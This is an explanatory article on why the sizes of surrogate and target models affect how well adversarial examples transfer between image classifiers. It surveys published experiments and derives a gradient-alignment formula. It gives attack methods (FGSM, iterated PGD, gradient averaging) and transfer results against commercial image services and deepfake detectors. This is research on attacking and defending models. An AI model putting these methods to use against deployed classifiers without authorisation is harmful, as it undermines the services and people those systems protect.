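# Why surrogate and target capacity affect adversarial transferability

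## Surrogate models, target models and what capacity means

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, altered slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after searching for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image. For every network they studied, they found changes that a person could hardly see. Other networks, some with a different number of layers and some trained on different images, also misclassified a share of the altered images. Researchers call this effect transferability. It matters in practice because an attacker who cannot inspect a model can build examples on another one and hope that they also fool the first.

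How often adversarial examples transfer from a surrogate model to a target model depends partly on the size of both models, and researchers disagree about why. Some explanations concern the two models' gradients. Others concern the way networks pack features into their layers, or non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. All of these explanations rely on the word "size", which can mean several different things.

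### From surrogate to target

The surrogate is the model whose gradients the attacker uses to build an adversarial example. The target is the model on which the attacker tries the finished example. Under the usual rules, as described in *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), the attacker has the surrogate's architecture, parameters and gradients but not the target's parameters or gradients, and sends the target no queries while building the example. In a white-box attack, the attacker builds the example with the target's own gradients.

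In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used Inception v3, a large image classifier, as the surrogate to make altered versions of a picture of the class "washer", with perturbations of several sizes. They printed the clean and altered pictures and pointed a phone at the printouts, using a demonstration app that classifies whatever is in front of the camera. The app labelled the clean print "washer" and misclassified the altered ones. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the app ran a different model from the surrogate, so it was a target in the strict sense. Kurakin and colleagues ran no detailed transfer experiments with printed images, so the washer example illustrates transfer but doesn't show how often it works.

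For that one needs the transfer rate, the share of examples built on the surrogate that the target misclassifies. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, write it, as a fraction of $N$ examples, like this:

$$\text{transfer rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_k f_k(x_i^{\text{adv}})\neq y_i\Big]$$

Here $f_k$ is the target's score for class $k$, $x_i^{\text{adv}}$ is the $i$-th adversarial example and $y_i$ is its true label. For their experiments on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Wu and colleagues used only images that every model in the comparison classified correctly. Without such a filter, the target's ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks, which biases the comparison by size because larger models tend to make fewer of them. Many papers instead report the target's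 accuracy on the adversarial examples, where lower accuracy means more transfer.

A transfer rate also means little without the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change to the input that the attack may make, measured in a stated norm. Under the maximum norm ($\ell_\infty$), no single pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$), the limit applies to the length of the whole change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest stay the same. Budgets in different norms therefore can't be compared directly. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) used Euclidean budgets of up to 5 on images of handwritten digits. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a maximum-norm budget of 0.3 on digits of the same format, 784 pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Changing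 every pixel by 0.3 produces a change of Euclidean length 8.4, which exceeds the Euclidean budget of 5.

The perturbation budget can outweigh every other factor. Szegedy and colleagues trained two digit classifiers with the same architecture on separate halves of the data. The second classifier had an error rate of 5.9% on adversarial examples built on the first, which had an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel. When they scaled the same perturbations up to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%. Random noise of that size produced an error rate of 2.7%.

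### Gradients, attacks and adversarial training

A classifier's loss $J(x,y)$ measures how badly the model does on input $x$ with true label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x J(x,y)$. This input gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

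The simplest attack follows directly. For a small perturbation $\delta$ the loss grows by roughly $\delta\cdot\nabla_x J$. If no pixel may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the best choice is to move every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

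$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

They also explained why such small changes can have a large effect. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the perturbation shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The change per pixel stays at $\varepsilon$ while the total effect grows with the number of pixels. A logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error reached 99% error under FGSM at $\varepsilon=0.25$. FGSM is exact for that model but only approximate for a deep network, where the gradient changes as the image changes.

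The iterated attack deals with this by taking many small steps and computing the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ is a projection that clips any pixel outside the budget around the original image $x$. Mądry and colleagues call the procedure projected gradient descent (PGD) and usually start it from a random point within the budget. Wu and colleagues call it the iterative gradient sign method (IGSM). With one step and $\alpha=\varepsilon$, it reduces to FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one brightness level per step, on a scale of 0 to 255, and used 20 steps at $\varepsilon=16$.

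PGD is a much stronger white-box attack than FGSM. Mądry and colleagues tested both on a ResNet, a common type of image network, that correctly classified 92.7% of the small colour pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 27.5%, and seven steps of PGD reduced it to 1.2%. The stronger white-box attack does not always transfer better, though. The iterated attack transferred better in most of the pairs that Wu and colleagues tried, but the one-step attack transferred better from VGG networks (an older, plainer design) to ResNets and DenseNets.

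Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. At each stage of training the algorithm builds adversarial examples against the current model and then adjusts the weights to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues put this as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimum over the weights $\theta$ is the training. Their largest CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step white-box attack after adversarial training, compared with 3.5% after ordinary training, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. The method also requires enough capacity. Some of their small networks learned the task well enough from ordinary images but gave every image the same label after adversarial training.

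### Four things that "size" can mean

Papers most often quote parameter count, the number of weights and biases. Wu and colleagues plot their ImageNet surrogates by it and fairly describe it as a rough measure of capacity. *Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) proposes a measure of a model's effective dimensionality, which for many deep networks is a tiny fraction of the parameter count. Unlike the parameter count, this measure also varies with the number of training samples.

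Depth is the number of layers. In one set of experiments, Wu and colleagues trained digit classifiers with two, four and eight hidden layers of 500 units each. The width is the same at all three depths, but the parameter count, calculated from the layer sizes, rises from about 650,000 with two hidden layers to about 2.15 million with eight.

Width is the number of units or filters in a layer. Mądry and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 ResNet by making its layers ten times wider while keeping the same depth. The number of weights between two layers grows with the product of their widths, so making both layers ten times wider multiplies those weights by about a hundred. Adding layers also adds weights, so experiments on either depth or width also change the parameter count, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

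All three describe the network before training and set its capacity, the range of functions it could represent. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) explains that extra layers cannot shrink this range because they can pass their input on unchanged, so the deeper network can represent every function that the shallower one can.

Complexity, the fourth sense, belongs to the function that a particular network has actually learned. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the formula $ax^2+bx+c$. Its capacity is quadratic, since no choice of coefficients yields anything more complicated. With $a=0$, $b=1$ and $c=1$ it becomes $x+1$, a straight line. They define the capacity of a family of models as the upper bound on the complexity of its members:

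$$\text{capacity}(\mathcal{H})=\sup\{\text{complexity}(h):h\in\mathcal{H}\}$$

A trained network may fall far below that bound. How far depends on the data and the training procedure, including any regularisation (a penalty that discourages complicated solutions).

Demontis and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to tell the digit 8 from the digit 9, once without weight decay and once with a decay of 0.01. Weight decay is a form of regularisation that penalises large weights. Both versions have the same depth and width and about 42,000 parameters, but the penalised version is less complex. As Demontis and colleagues strengthened the decay, the average size of the network's input gradients fell, and so did its error under white-box attack. They had picked settings at which the two versions classify clean digits about equally well, which matters because heavy regularisation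 can also make a model less accurate. Szegedy and colleagues trained one linear digit classifier at several strengths of weight decay. The average distortion needed to fool it was more than twice as large at the strongest setting as at the weakest (0.14 against 0.062), but its error on clean test images also rose from 7.4% to 20%.

Demontis and colleagues warn that comparing complexity makes sense only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, because each algorithm has its own ways of controlling it. A neural network has its number of neurons and its weight decay, while a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes) has a penalty constant, and these settings share no common scale. The same limit applies to input gradients as a sign of complexity. In the digit experiments by Demontis and colleagues, a weakly regularised logistic classifier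 had the largest input gradients but was not the easiest model to fool. Hu and colleagues reach a similar view from theory, arguing that different types of model usually call for different complexity measures, whose results cannot be compared directly. The claim that the less complex model transfers better can therefore be tested on two versions of one network, but it has no clear meaning for a ResNet and a vision transformer, which have very different architectures, without a complexity measure that covers both.

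### Two questions about transfer and size

The question "Do larger models transfer better?" can refer to the size of the surrogate or the size of the target. Enlarging the surrogate while keeping the target fixed can change the transfer rate differently from enlarging the target while keeping the surrogate fixed, because transfer isn't symmetric. Wu and colleagues found that 47.6% of one-step examples built on a DenseNet succeeded against a VGG network, while 19.1% of those built on the same VGG network succeeded against the DenseNet.

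Mądry and colleagues crossed their simple and wide ResNets in both roles, with a separately initialised copy as the target each time. These are the target's accuracies under PGD when both networks had ordinary training:

| | Simple surrogate | Wide surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple target** | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| **Wide target** | 10.9% | 0.0% |

In the top row, the target is fixed and widening the surrogate lowers accuracy from 6.6% to 1.4%, which means more transfer. In the left column, the surrogate is fixed and widening the target raises accuracy from 6.6% to 10.9%, which means less transfer. Comparing only the simple pair with the wide pair would show accuracy dropping from 6.6% to 0.0%, but not which model was responsible. Even the left column needs careful interpretation, because the wide network is also more accurate on clean images (95.2% against 92.7%) and all four figures are close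 to zero.

Transfer experiments answer different questions depending on how they choose their models. Wu and colleagues attacked one fixed VGG network from many surrogates, which tests the effect of the surrogate's size. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes a more controlled version, in which the surrogates share one architecture and differ only in how strongly they favour simple functions. Awad and colleagues used small surrogates and mostly larger targets from several families. This can show whether adversarial examples transfer from small models to large ones, but not whether small surrogates work better than large ones, because the main comparison includes no large surrogates.

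Confusing the two questions can also make a target look safer than it is. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that, with one of its two attacks, examples from a single surrogate fooled a detector only 7.21% of the time on average. When examples from many surrogates were pooled, and an attack on an image counted as successful if any of them fooled the detector, the median success rate against a detector was 96.94%. That is an upper bound, since a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which surrogate to use for which image. But the detectors were the same in both counts, so the low first figure came from the surrogates, not from robustness in the targets.

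## How transfer changes with the size of each model

The most direct test of depth uses handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers that differed only in their number of hidden layers and tried each one as a surrogate against the others. The attack was FGSM with a budget of 40 brightness levels out of 255. A network with no hidden layers is a linear classifier, which computes the ten digit scores directly from the pixels. These are the transfer rates:

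| Hidden layers in surrogate | Target with 0 | Target with 2 | Target with 4 | Target with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 62.9% | 62.9% | 64.4% |
| **2** | 52.9% | – | 48.3% | 49.4% |
| **4** | 47.3% | 43.1% | – | 44.8% |
| **8** | 31.2% | 29.2% | 29.0% | – |

The transfer rate falls in every column as the surrogate gets deeper. Against the target with two hidden layers, it drops from 62.9% with the linear surrogate to 29.2% with the deepest one. The target's depth has much less effect, changing the rate by at most 4.6 percentage points in any row. The linear network's examples fooled the eight-layer network 64.4% of the time, compared with 31.2% in the reverse direction.

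Wu and colleagues report that all these networks reached more than 98% accuracy on test images, but the linear digit classifier that Szegedy and colleagues trained never got below 7.4% error. The linear model in the top row may therefore be less accurate than the others. The trend doesn't depend on that row, since the rates also fall steadily from two hidden layers to eight.

### Depth on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

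The pattern is less regular on CIFAR-10. Here Wu and colleagues used FGSM with a budget of 10 brightness levels and three ResNets with 20, 44 and 56 layers, plus a DenseNet:

| Surrogate | ResNet-20 target | ResNet-44 target | ResNet-56 target | DenseNet target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-20** | – | 70.4% | 64.0% | 71.6% |
| **ResNet-44** | 65.4% | – | 57.1% | 65.8% |
| **ResNet-56** | 66.2% | 62.9% | – | 40.3% |

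The shallowest ResNet is the best of the three surrogates wherever the table allows a comparison. It also has the lowest test accuracy (92.4%, against 93.7% and 93.8%), so lower accuracy doesn't explain why the deeper surrogates transfer worse. But ResNet-56 does slightly better than ResNet-44 against the ResNet-20 target, an exception noted in the paper. The largest drop, from 65.8% to 40.3% against the DenseNet, is based on a single pair of networks. The table doesn't include the DenseNet as a surrogate, but in another experiment in the paper, with the same attack and budget, its transfer rate against ResNet-20 was 72.0%, higher than that of either deeper ResNet.

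Wu and colleagues tested surrogates on ImageNet against a fixed target, VGG-19. They excluded other VGG networks as surrogates because their similarity to the target would have given them an advantage. The best surrogates were accurate and small. Adversarial examples transferred much worse from surrogates with either a high error rate or many parameters. Wu and colleagues conclude that deep models make poor surrogates, but say they don't fully understand why.

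A second ImageNet experiment paired a smaller and a larger network from each of three families. These are the transfer rates for the iterated attack, with five steps and a budget of 15:

| Surrogate | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-13 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-18** | – | 43.4% | 58.0% | 51.7% | 49.2% | 35.8% |
| **ResNet-101** | 57.2% | – | 41.6% | 40.0% | 46.9% | 43.2% |
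| **VGG-13** | 26.8% | 10.8% | – | 90.7% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| **VGG-16** | 26.1% | 11.1% | 91.1% | – | 16.8% | 13.2% |
| **DenseNet-121** | 63.8% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 57.8% | – | 73.6% |
| **DenseNet-161** | 56.3% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% | – |

When the surrogate comes from a different family, the larger model in each target pair always misclassifies fewer adversarial examples than the smaller one. The one-step attack gives the same result, for 24 comparisons in total. Ordinary mistakes can't explain the difference, because the test includes only correctly classified images. But the larger networks are also more accurate, and may classify these images correctly by a wider margin.

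The effect of the surrogate's size is weaker. Across the same two attacks, the smaller surrogate of a pair did better against the other families in 14 of 24 comparisons. The two VGG networks differ by only three layers, which should make little difference, and without them the count is 12 of 16. Under the iterated attack, the larger ResNet or DenseNet surrogate did better only twice, both times against a large target. ResNet-101 beat ResNet-18 against DenseNet-161 (43.2% to 35.8%), and DenseNet-161 beat DenseNet-121 against ResNet-101 (54.6% to 50.7%).

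Whether the smaller or larger model is the better surrogate can depend on how size is measured. Adversarial examples from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while those from VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 15.9% of the time. (The paper's text gives 19.1% for the second figure, but that is the one-step rate.) DenseNet-121, the better surrogate, is the smaller model by parameter count, with about 8 million parameters against about 133 million, but the larger by depth, with 121 layers against 13.

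### Width, and the effect of clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues varied width instead and concluded that transfer decreases as capacity grows. They compared networks of the same architecture, sometimes with layers of different sizes, because they expected transfer to be strongest between similar networks. On digits, they doubled the filters in both convolutional layers of an ordinarily trained network, and a second copy of that network then classified slightly more of the transferred examples correctly.

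Their main evidence on CIFAR-10 comes from adversarially trained ResNets. Under PGD, a simple target kept 57.7% accuracy on examples from another simple network, while a wide target kept 64.2% on examples from another wide network. That looks like less transfer between the wide networks. But the wide network was also more accurate on clean images, with 87.3% against 79.4%. If an image that a network misclassifies when clean stays misclassified under attack, the share of its correct answers that the attack spoils is

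$$\text{share spoiled}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy on transferred examples}}{\text{accuracy on clean images}}$$

For the four combinations of adversarially trained networks, this gives:

| | Simple surrogate | Wide surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple target** | 27.3% | 17.9% |
| **Wide target** | 17.4% | 26.5% |

After accounting for clean accuracy, the gap between the simple pair and the wide pair shrinks from 6.5 points to less than one, so most of the apparent effect of capacity was a difference in clean accuracy. Transfer is about nine points higher when the two networks have the same width. FGSM shows the same pattern, with 24.2% and 23.3% for the matching pairs and about 16% for the others.

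With ordinary training, widening the surrogate increased transfer under both FGSM and PGD. Under FGSM, replacing the simple surrogate with the wide one lowered the simple target's accuracy from 32.9% to 27.6% and the wide target's from 34.9% to 21.3%. These results conflict with the paper's headline claim and with the depth results of Wu and colleagues. Extra width may not have the same effect as extra depth, although two sizes of one network are weak evidence for this.

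### Surrogates of middling or larger size

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial examples on commercial image services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu, where attackers don't know the target model's design. They combined different surrogates, training methods and attacks into 180 settings and built 36,000 adversarial examples for each of two tasks. They concluded that the surrogate's depth "has a non-monotonic effect on the transferability", meaning that a surrogate of intermediate depth can transfer better than both shallower and deeper ones. They call this an effect of complexity, but they measure complexity by layers and parameters, so the finding applies to capacity.

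The evidence that surrogates of medium depth transfer best is mixed. In object recognition, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well against the four commercial services. In classifying faces as male or female, ResNet-18 did best, with ResNet-50 about two percentage points behind. A middle depth did best in two other experiments. Against a VGG-16 that Mao and colleagues trained themselves, ResNet-34 transferred better than ResNet-18 (p = 0.028) and ResNet-50 (p = 0.035). Against the commercial services, a VGG-16 surrogate succeeded 7.8 percentage points more often than VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 matched VGG-11.

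If transfer peaked smoothly at a middle depth, VGG-13 and VGG-19 should have done at least a little better than VGG-11. One unusually good VGG-16 would produce the same result, and the experiment, which fine-tuned publicly available networks, can't rule that out. Poor transfer from very small networks is easier to explain, because a network that has barely learned the task makes a poor surrogate. Mao and colleagues point out that a two-layer network like the one Demontis and colleagues used reaches only about 15% accuracy on their ten-class object task, where guessing would give 10%.

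*NetGuise* (2026) gives clearer evidence for larger surrogates, though outside image classification. It describes a system that alters network traffic so that classifiers mislabel it. It reports that examples from UniNet, the higher-capacity surrogate, transferred better and more consistently in all three test environments than examples from the smaller FastFlow, which did particularly badly against transformer-based classifiers. But UniNet and FastFlow also have different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capacity.

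Small surrogates have continued to do well on images. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020), ResNet-18 gave the strongest transfer of the surrogates compared. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) reports that ResNet-18 was a better surrogate than ResNet-101 against seven targets, including convolutional networks and transformers. Its attack computes gradients on transformed copies of the image, and the paper notes that the surrogate's response to those transformations matters as well as its capacity.

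### Larger targets with defences

Wu and colleagues' ImageNet targets had no defence. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested whether larger targets are also safer after adversarial training. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4/255, or four brightness levels. An attack succeeded if it changed the target's answer. Three of their targets had the same standard adversarial training but differed in size: ResNet-18 with 12 million parameters, ResNet-50 with 26 million and WideResNet-50-2 with 69 million.

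They tried several kinds of attack. AutoAttack is a standard white-box test. Pure transfer attacks, such as MI-FGSM and LGV, build the example entirely on surrogates. Query attacks, such as Square and SignFlip, use no surrogate and adjust the example according to the target's answers. BASES and TREMBA combine surrogates with queries. The success rates were:

| Attack | Information used | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 |
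|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | target's gradients | 50.53% | 43.84% | 42.87% |
| MI-FGSM | surrogate only | 1.28% | 1.68% | 1.34% |
| LGV | surrogate only | 2.27% | 2.92% | 2.58% |
| BASES | surrogates and queries | 2.36% | 2.83% | 2.35% |
| TREMBA | surrogates and queries | 4.06% | 3.56% | 3.22% |
| Square | queries only | 20.58% | 16.05% | 15.09% |
| SignFlip | queries only | 4.60% | 4.29% | 3.79% |

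The larger targets resisted AutoAttack and both query attacks better, but not pure transfer attacks. All ten transfer attacks had their lowest success rate against the smallest target and their highest against the middle one. Among the hybrid attacks, TREMBA's success rate fell with target size but that of BASES did not, so the use of queries doesn't by itself determine whether larger targets resist an attack better.

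The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from the transfer rates. The usual surrogate was an ordinarily trained WideResNet-50-2, which resembles the two larger targets more than it resembles ResNet-18. That resemblance could have offset any protection the larger targets gained from their size. The rates are also tiny, and a difference of 0.4 percentage points amounts to about 20 images. By comparison, nearly all of the pure transfer attacks with the same budget succeeded more than 40% of the time against an undefended ResNet-50.

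Djilani and colleagues found the same inconsistency in much larger models with stronger defences. They tested ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer, each at about 88 million and about 197 million parameters. AutoAttack's success rate was lower against the larger versions, falling from 28.0% to 26.0% for ConvNeXt and from 27.1% to 26.0% for Swin. Of the ten pure transfer attacks, eight did worse against the larger ConvNeXt, but all ten did better against the larger Swin. None of the ten succeeded more than 1.2% of the time against any of the four models.

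### What else changes along with size

A small surrogate may transfer badly because it is inaccurate, which can hide the effect of its size. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wu and colleagues, LeNet, a small, old network, classified only 76.9% of clean test images correctly. Its one-step adversarial examples fooled ResNet-20 and the DenseNet about 29% of the time, while those two networks fooled each other about 72% of the time. This suggests that a surrogate needs reasonable accuracy before its small size can be an advantage, not that small surrogates transfer badly in general. Above that level, higher accuracy doesn't reliably improve transfer. Mao and colleagues found that pretraining raised the accuracy of their object classifiers by about 5% but slightly reduced how often the classifiers' adversarial examples made the commercial services miss the correct label.

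Architecture and training history can produce differences as large as those that size produces. The 2026 study *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* measured this with 60 detectors, built from six network designs (backbones), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. It compared pairs of detectors that shared one of these properties with pairs that didn't, while holding the other measured properties fixed. One attack was AutoAttack. The other, CW-EOT, looks for perturbations that survive small rotations, shifts and added noise. The table gives the increase in transfer, in percentage points, when surrogate and target share each property:

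| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Architecture family | 3.73 | 7.12 |

The 22-point increase from a shared backbone is about as large as the whole effect of surrogate depth in some columns of the digit table. A similar advantage for matching networks might explain why the adversarially trained ResNets of Mądry and colleagues transferred best to networks of their own width. If only the small surrogate shares the target's pretraining, it will seem better than the large one for a reason unrelated to size. The training method matters too. In the experiments of Awad and colleagues, adversarially training only the surrogate lowered the average accuracy of ordinary targets from 32.88% to 26.58%.

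The number of attack steps can change whether a smaller or larger surrogate transfers better. Against DenseNet-161, Wu and colleagues found that ResNet-18 was a slightly better surrogate than ResNet-101 with a one-step attack (30.0% to 28.7%) but clearly worse with an iterated one. The iterated attack usually transferred better than the one-step attack in their experiments, but *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, reports the opposite for all seven undefended targets other than the surrogate. Its examples from ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 54.6% of the time with one step and 36.5% with plain iteration.

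Step size may explain part of that disagreement. Wu and colleagues took five steps of 5 brightness levels within a budget of 15, so most pixels could reach the limit even if some steps pointed the other way. The benchmark takes ten steps of 1.6 levels within a budget of 16, so a pixel reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. With these smaller steps, the iterated perturbation can be much shorter in Euclidean length than the one-step perturbation under the same maximum-norm budget. Mao and colleagues found that success against the commercial services had a correlation above 0.8 with Euclidean length, but at most 0.41 with the maximum change to a pixel. In their statistical model of the object task, including the choice of attack raised the share of explained variation from 66% to 90%, and adding the surrogate's depth left it at 90%.

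The benchmark by Wang and colleagues follows common practice in using 1,000 ImageNet images, a maximum-norm budget of 16/255 and, unless stated otherwise, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. These settings make attacks easier to compare, but the effect of surrogate size can't be measured with a single surrogate. The targets differ in architecture as well as size, so differences in success rate can't be attributed to size alone. With MI-FGSM, the success rate ranged from 37.4% to 57.9% against the other three convolutional networks and from 14.5% to 28.1% against four transformers. The budget is four times the one Djilani and colleagues used, so success rates from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

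Transfer also varies by chance with a network's random starting weights. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in those weights. They used two as surrogates, with the same attack settings, and the other 100 as targets. Among examples that fooled at least one target, the two surrogates gave the same outcome only 27% of the time. Transfer also varied greatly from one test image to another. These results are for individual examples, and two surrogates can differ on many images yet have the same average transfer rate. Even so, a gap of one or two percentage points between single networks of different sizes is weak evidence that size affects transfer, unless the gap recurs with other starting weights.

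### Facts to be explained

An explanation of how size affects transfer has to fit these observations:

1. Among accurate networks of one design, shallower surrogates usually transfer better. The effect is strong on digits and less regular on photographs.
2. Some larger surrogates do better, including the wider of two ordinarily trained ResNets and some deep surrogates against deep targets.
3. Surrogates that haven't learned the task well transfer poorly, however small they are.
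4. Larger undefended ImageNet targets misclassify fewer transferred examples, but on digits the target's depth hardly matters.
5. Larger adversarially trained targets resist white-box attacks better without consistently resisting transfer attacks better.
6. Transfer between two models can be several times higher in one direction than in the other.

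## Gradient alignment and the sensitivity of the target

Demontis and colleagues attribute transfer mainly to two quantities, gradient alignment and gradient size. Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the target's input gradients. Gradient size is the length of the target's input gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to small changes in the image. Because gradient size depends only on the target, enlarging the surrogate can change only the alignment, while enlarging the target can change both.

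### Deriving the formula

Write $g=\nabla_x J(x,y)$ for the target's input gradient and $\hat g$ for the surrogate's gradient at the same image. Demontis and colleagues measure transfer by the target's loss on the finished example. For a small perturbation $\delta$, that loss is roughly linear:

$$J(x+\delta,y)\approx J(x,y)+\delta\cdot g$$

The approximation is good if the perturbation is small or the target's loss curves little over that distance, as in a strongly regularised model.

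The attacker doesn't know $g$ and so maximises $\delta\cdot\hat g$ instead. Under a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$, the best choice is to spend the whole budget in the direction of the surrogate's gradient:

$$\hat\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g}{\|\hat g\|_2}$$

Putting this perturbation into the first equation gives the increase in the target's loss:

$$\Delta J\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2}=\varepsilon\times\underbrace{\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2\,\|g\|_2}}_{R,\ \text{alignment}}\times\underbrace{\|g\|_2}_{S,\ \text{gradient size}}$$

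The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels because the attacker uses only its direction. In a white-box attack, the surrogate and target gradients are the same, so $R=1$ and the loss grows by $\varepsilon S$. $R$ is therefore the fraction of the white-box increase in loss that the transferred attack achieves.

Suppose models A and B have gradients of size 4 and 1, their alignment is 0.3, and the perturbation budget is 1. An example built on B raises A's loss by $1\times0.3\times4=1.2$. An example built on A raises B's loss by $1\times0.3\times1=0.3$. The alignment is the same in both directions, but the effect is four times larger when the more sensitive model is the target.

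Real networks are often less well aligned than this. *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu and Zhu, 2020) plots average cosines of at most about 0.2 between pairs of ImageNet networks. A cosine of 0.2 is still far above chance, because two random directions in the 150,528-dimensional space of standard ImageNet inputs typically have a cosine of about 0.003.

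### The experiments on digits

To test the account, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. In each of ten repetitions, they used 5,900 images to train the targets, a separate 5,900 to train the surrogates and 1,000 to test them. They did not use the targets' predictions to label the surrogates' data.

Besides the small neural network with and without weight decay, the experiments also used high- and low-complexity versions of logistic classifiers, ridge classifiers (linear models with a penalty on large weights), two kinds of support vector machine, and random forests. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, have no usable gradients, so they served only as targets.

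For all five types of classifier that have gradients, the low-complexity version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Demontis and colleagues compared the errors at a budget of 1 with a two-sided binomial test over the ten repetitions. Every p-value was below 0.01, which is possible in this test only if all ten repetitions agree. But the repetitions draw on the same pool of images, so they are less independent than the test assumes. Across different types, nonlinear classifiers tended to be less vulnerable than linear ones, despite their greater capacity.

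Attacks crafted on the low-complexity versions transferred better, again with p-values below 0.01 for every type. These surrogates did about as well when trained on only 20% of the surrogate data.

Demontis and colleagues computed the average cosine between the gradients of each surrogate and target on unmodified test images. They compared it with the nearest measurable equivalent of $R$, which is the target's error under the transferred attack divided by its error under a white-box attack. This ratio rose with the cosine. The correlation was statistically significant, although the same few classifiers appear in many of the pairs. A second set of experiments, which used 5,000 yes-or-no features of Android apps to detect malware, confirmed the main findings.

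The formula fails for random forests. A forest's output is constant between the thresholds of its trees, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the formula predicts no transfer. Yet examples built on most of the other classifiers fooled the forests even at small budgets. One tree had a split at a brightness of 0.002 for a certain pixel, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The image was close to a decision boundary, which could not be detected from the gradient.

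### Other evidence on alignment

Alignment and transfer could be correlated because both depend on something else. A stronger test changes the perturbation's direction while keeping the target fixed. Wu and colleagues did this by averaging the surrogate's gradient over many noisy copies of the image. On ImageNet, the averaged gradient had a higher cosine similarity to the target's gradient than the original gradient, and the similarity rose further as they added copies.

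Averaging the surrogate's gradient over noisy copies of the input also improved transfer. On CIFAR-10, with a one-step attack and 100 noisy copies, the transfer rate rose from 71.6% to 90.0% from ResNet-20 to the DenseNet, and from 72.0% to 90.5% in the other direction. A one-step sign attack moves almost every pixel by the full budget regardless of which gradient it uses, so a larger perturbation can't explain the gain. Wu and Zhu found that averaging also helped one-step attacks on ImageNet at every budget they tried. The surrogates stayed the same size, so alignment can change a great deal without any change in capacity.

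The formula uses the gradients at the original image, which makes it less suitable for iterated attacks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked the cosine between surrogate and target gradients during an iterated attack. After some initial steps, the two gradients became increasingly different. High alignment at the start therefore doesn't guarantee that later steps will raise the target's loss.

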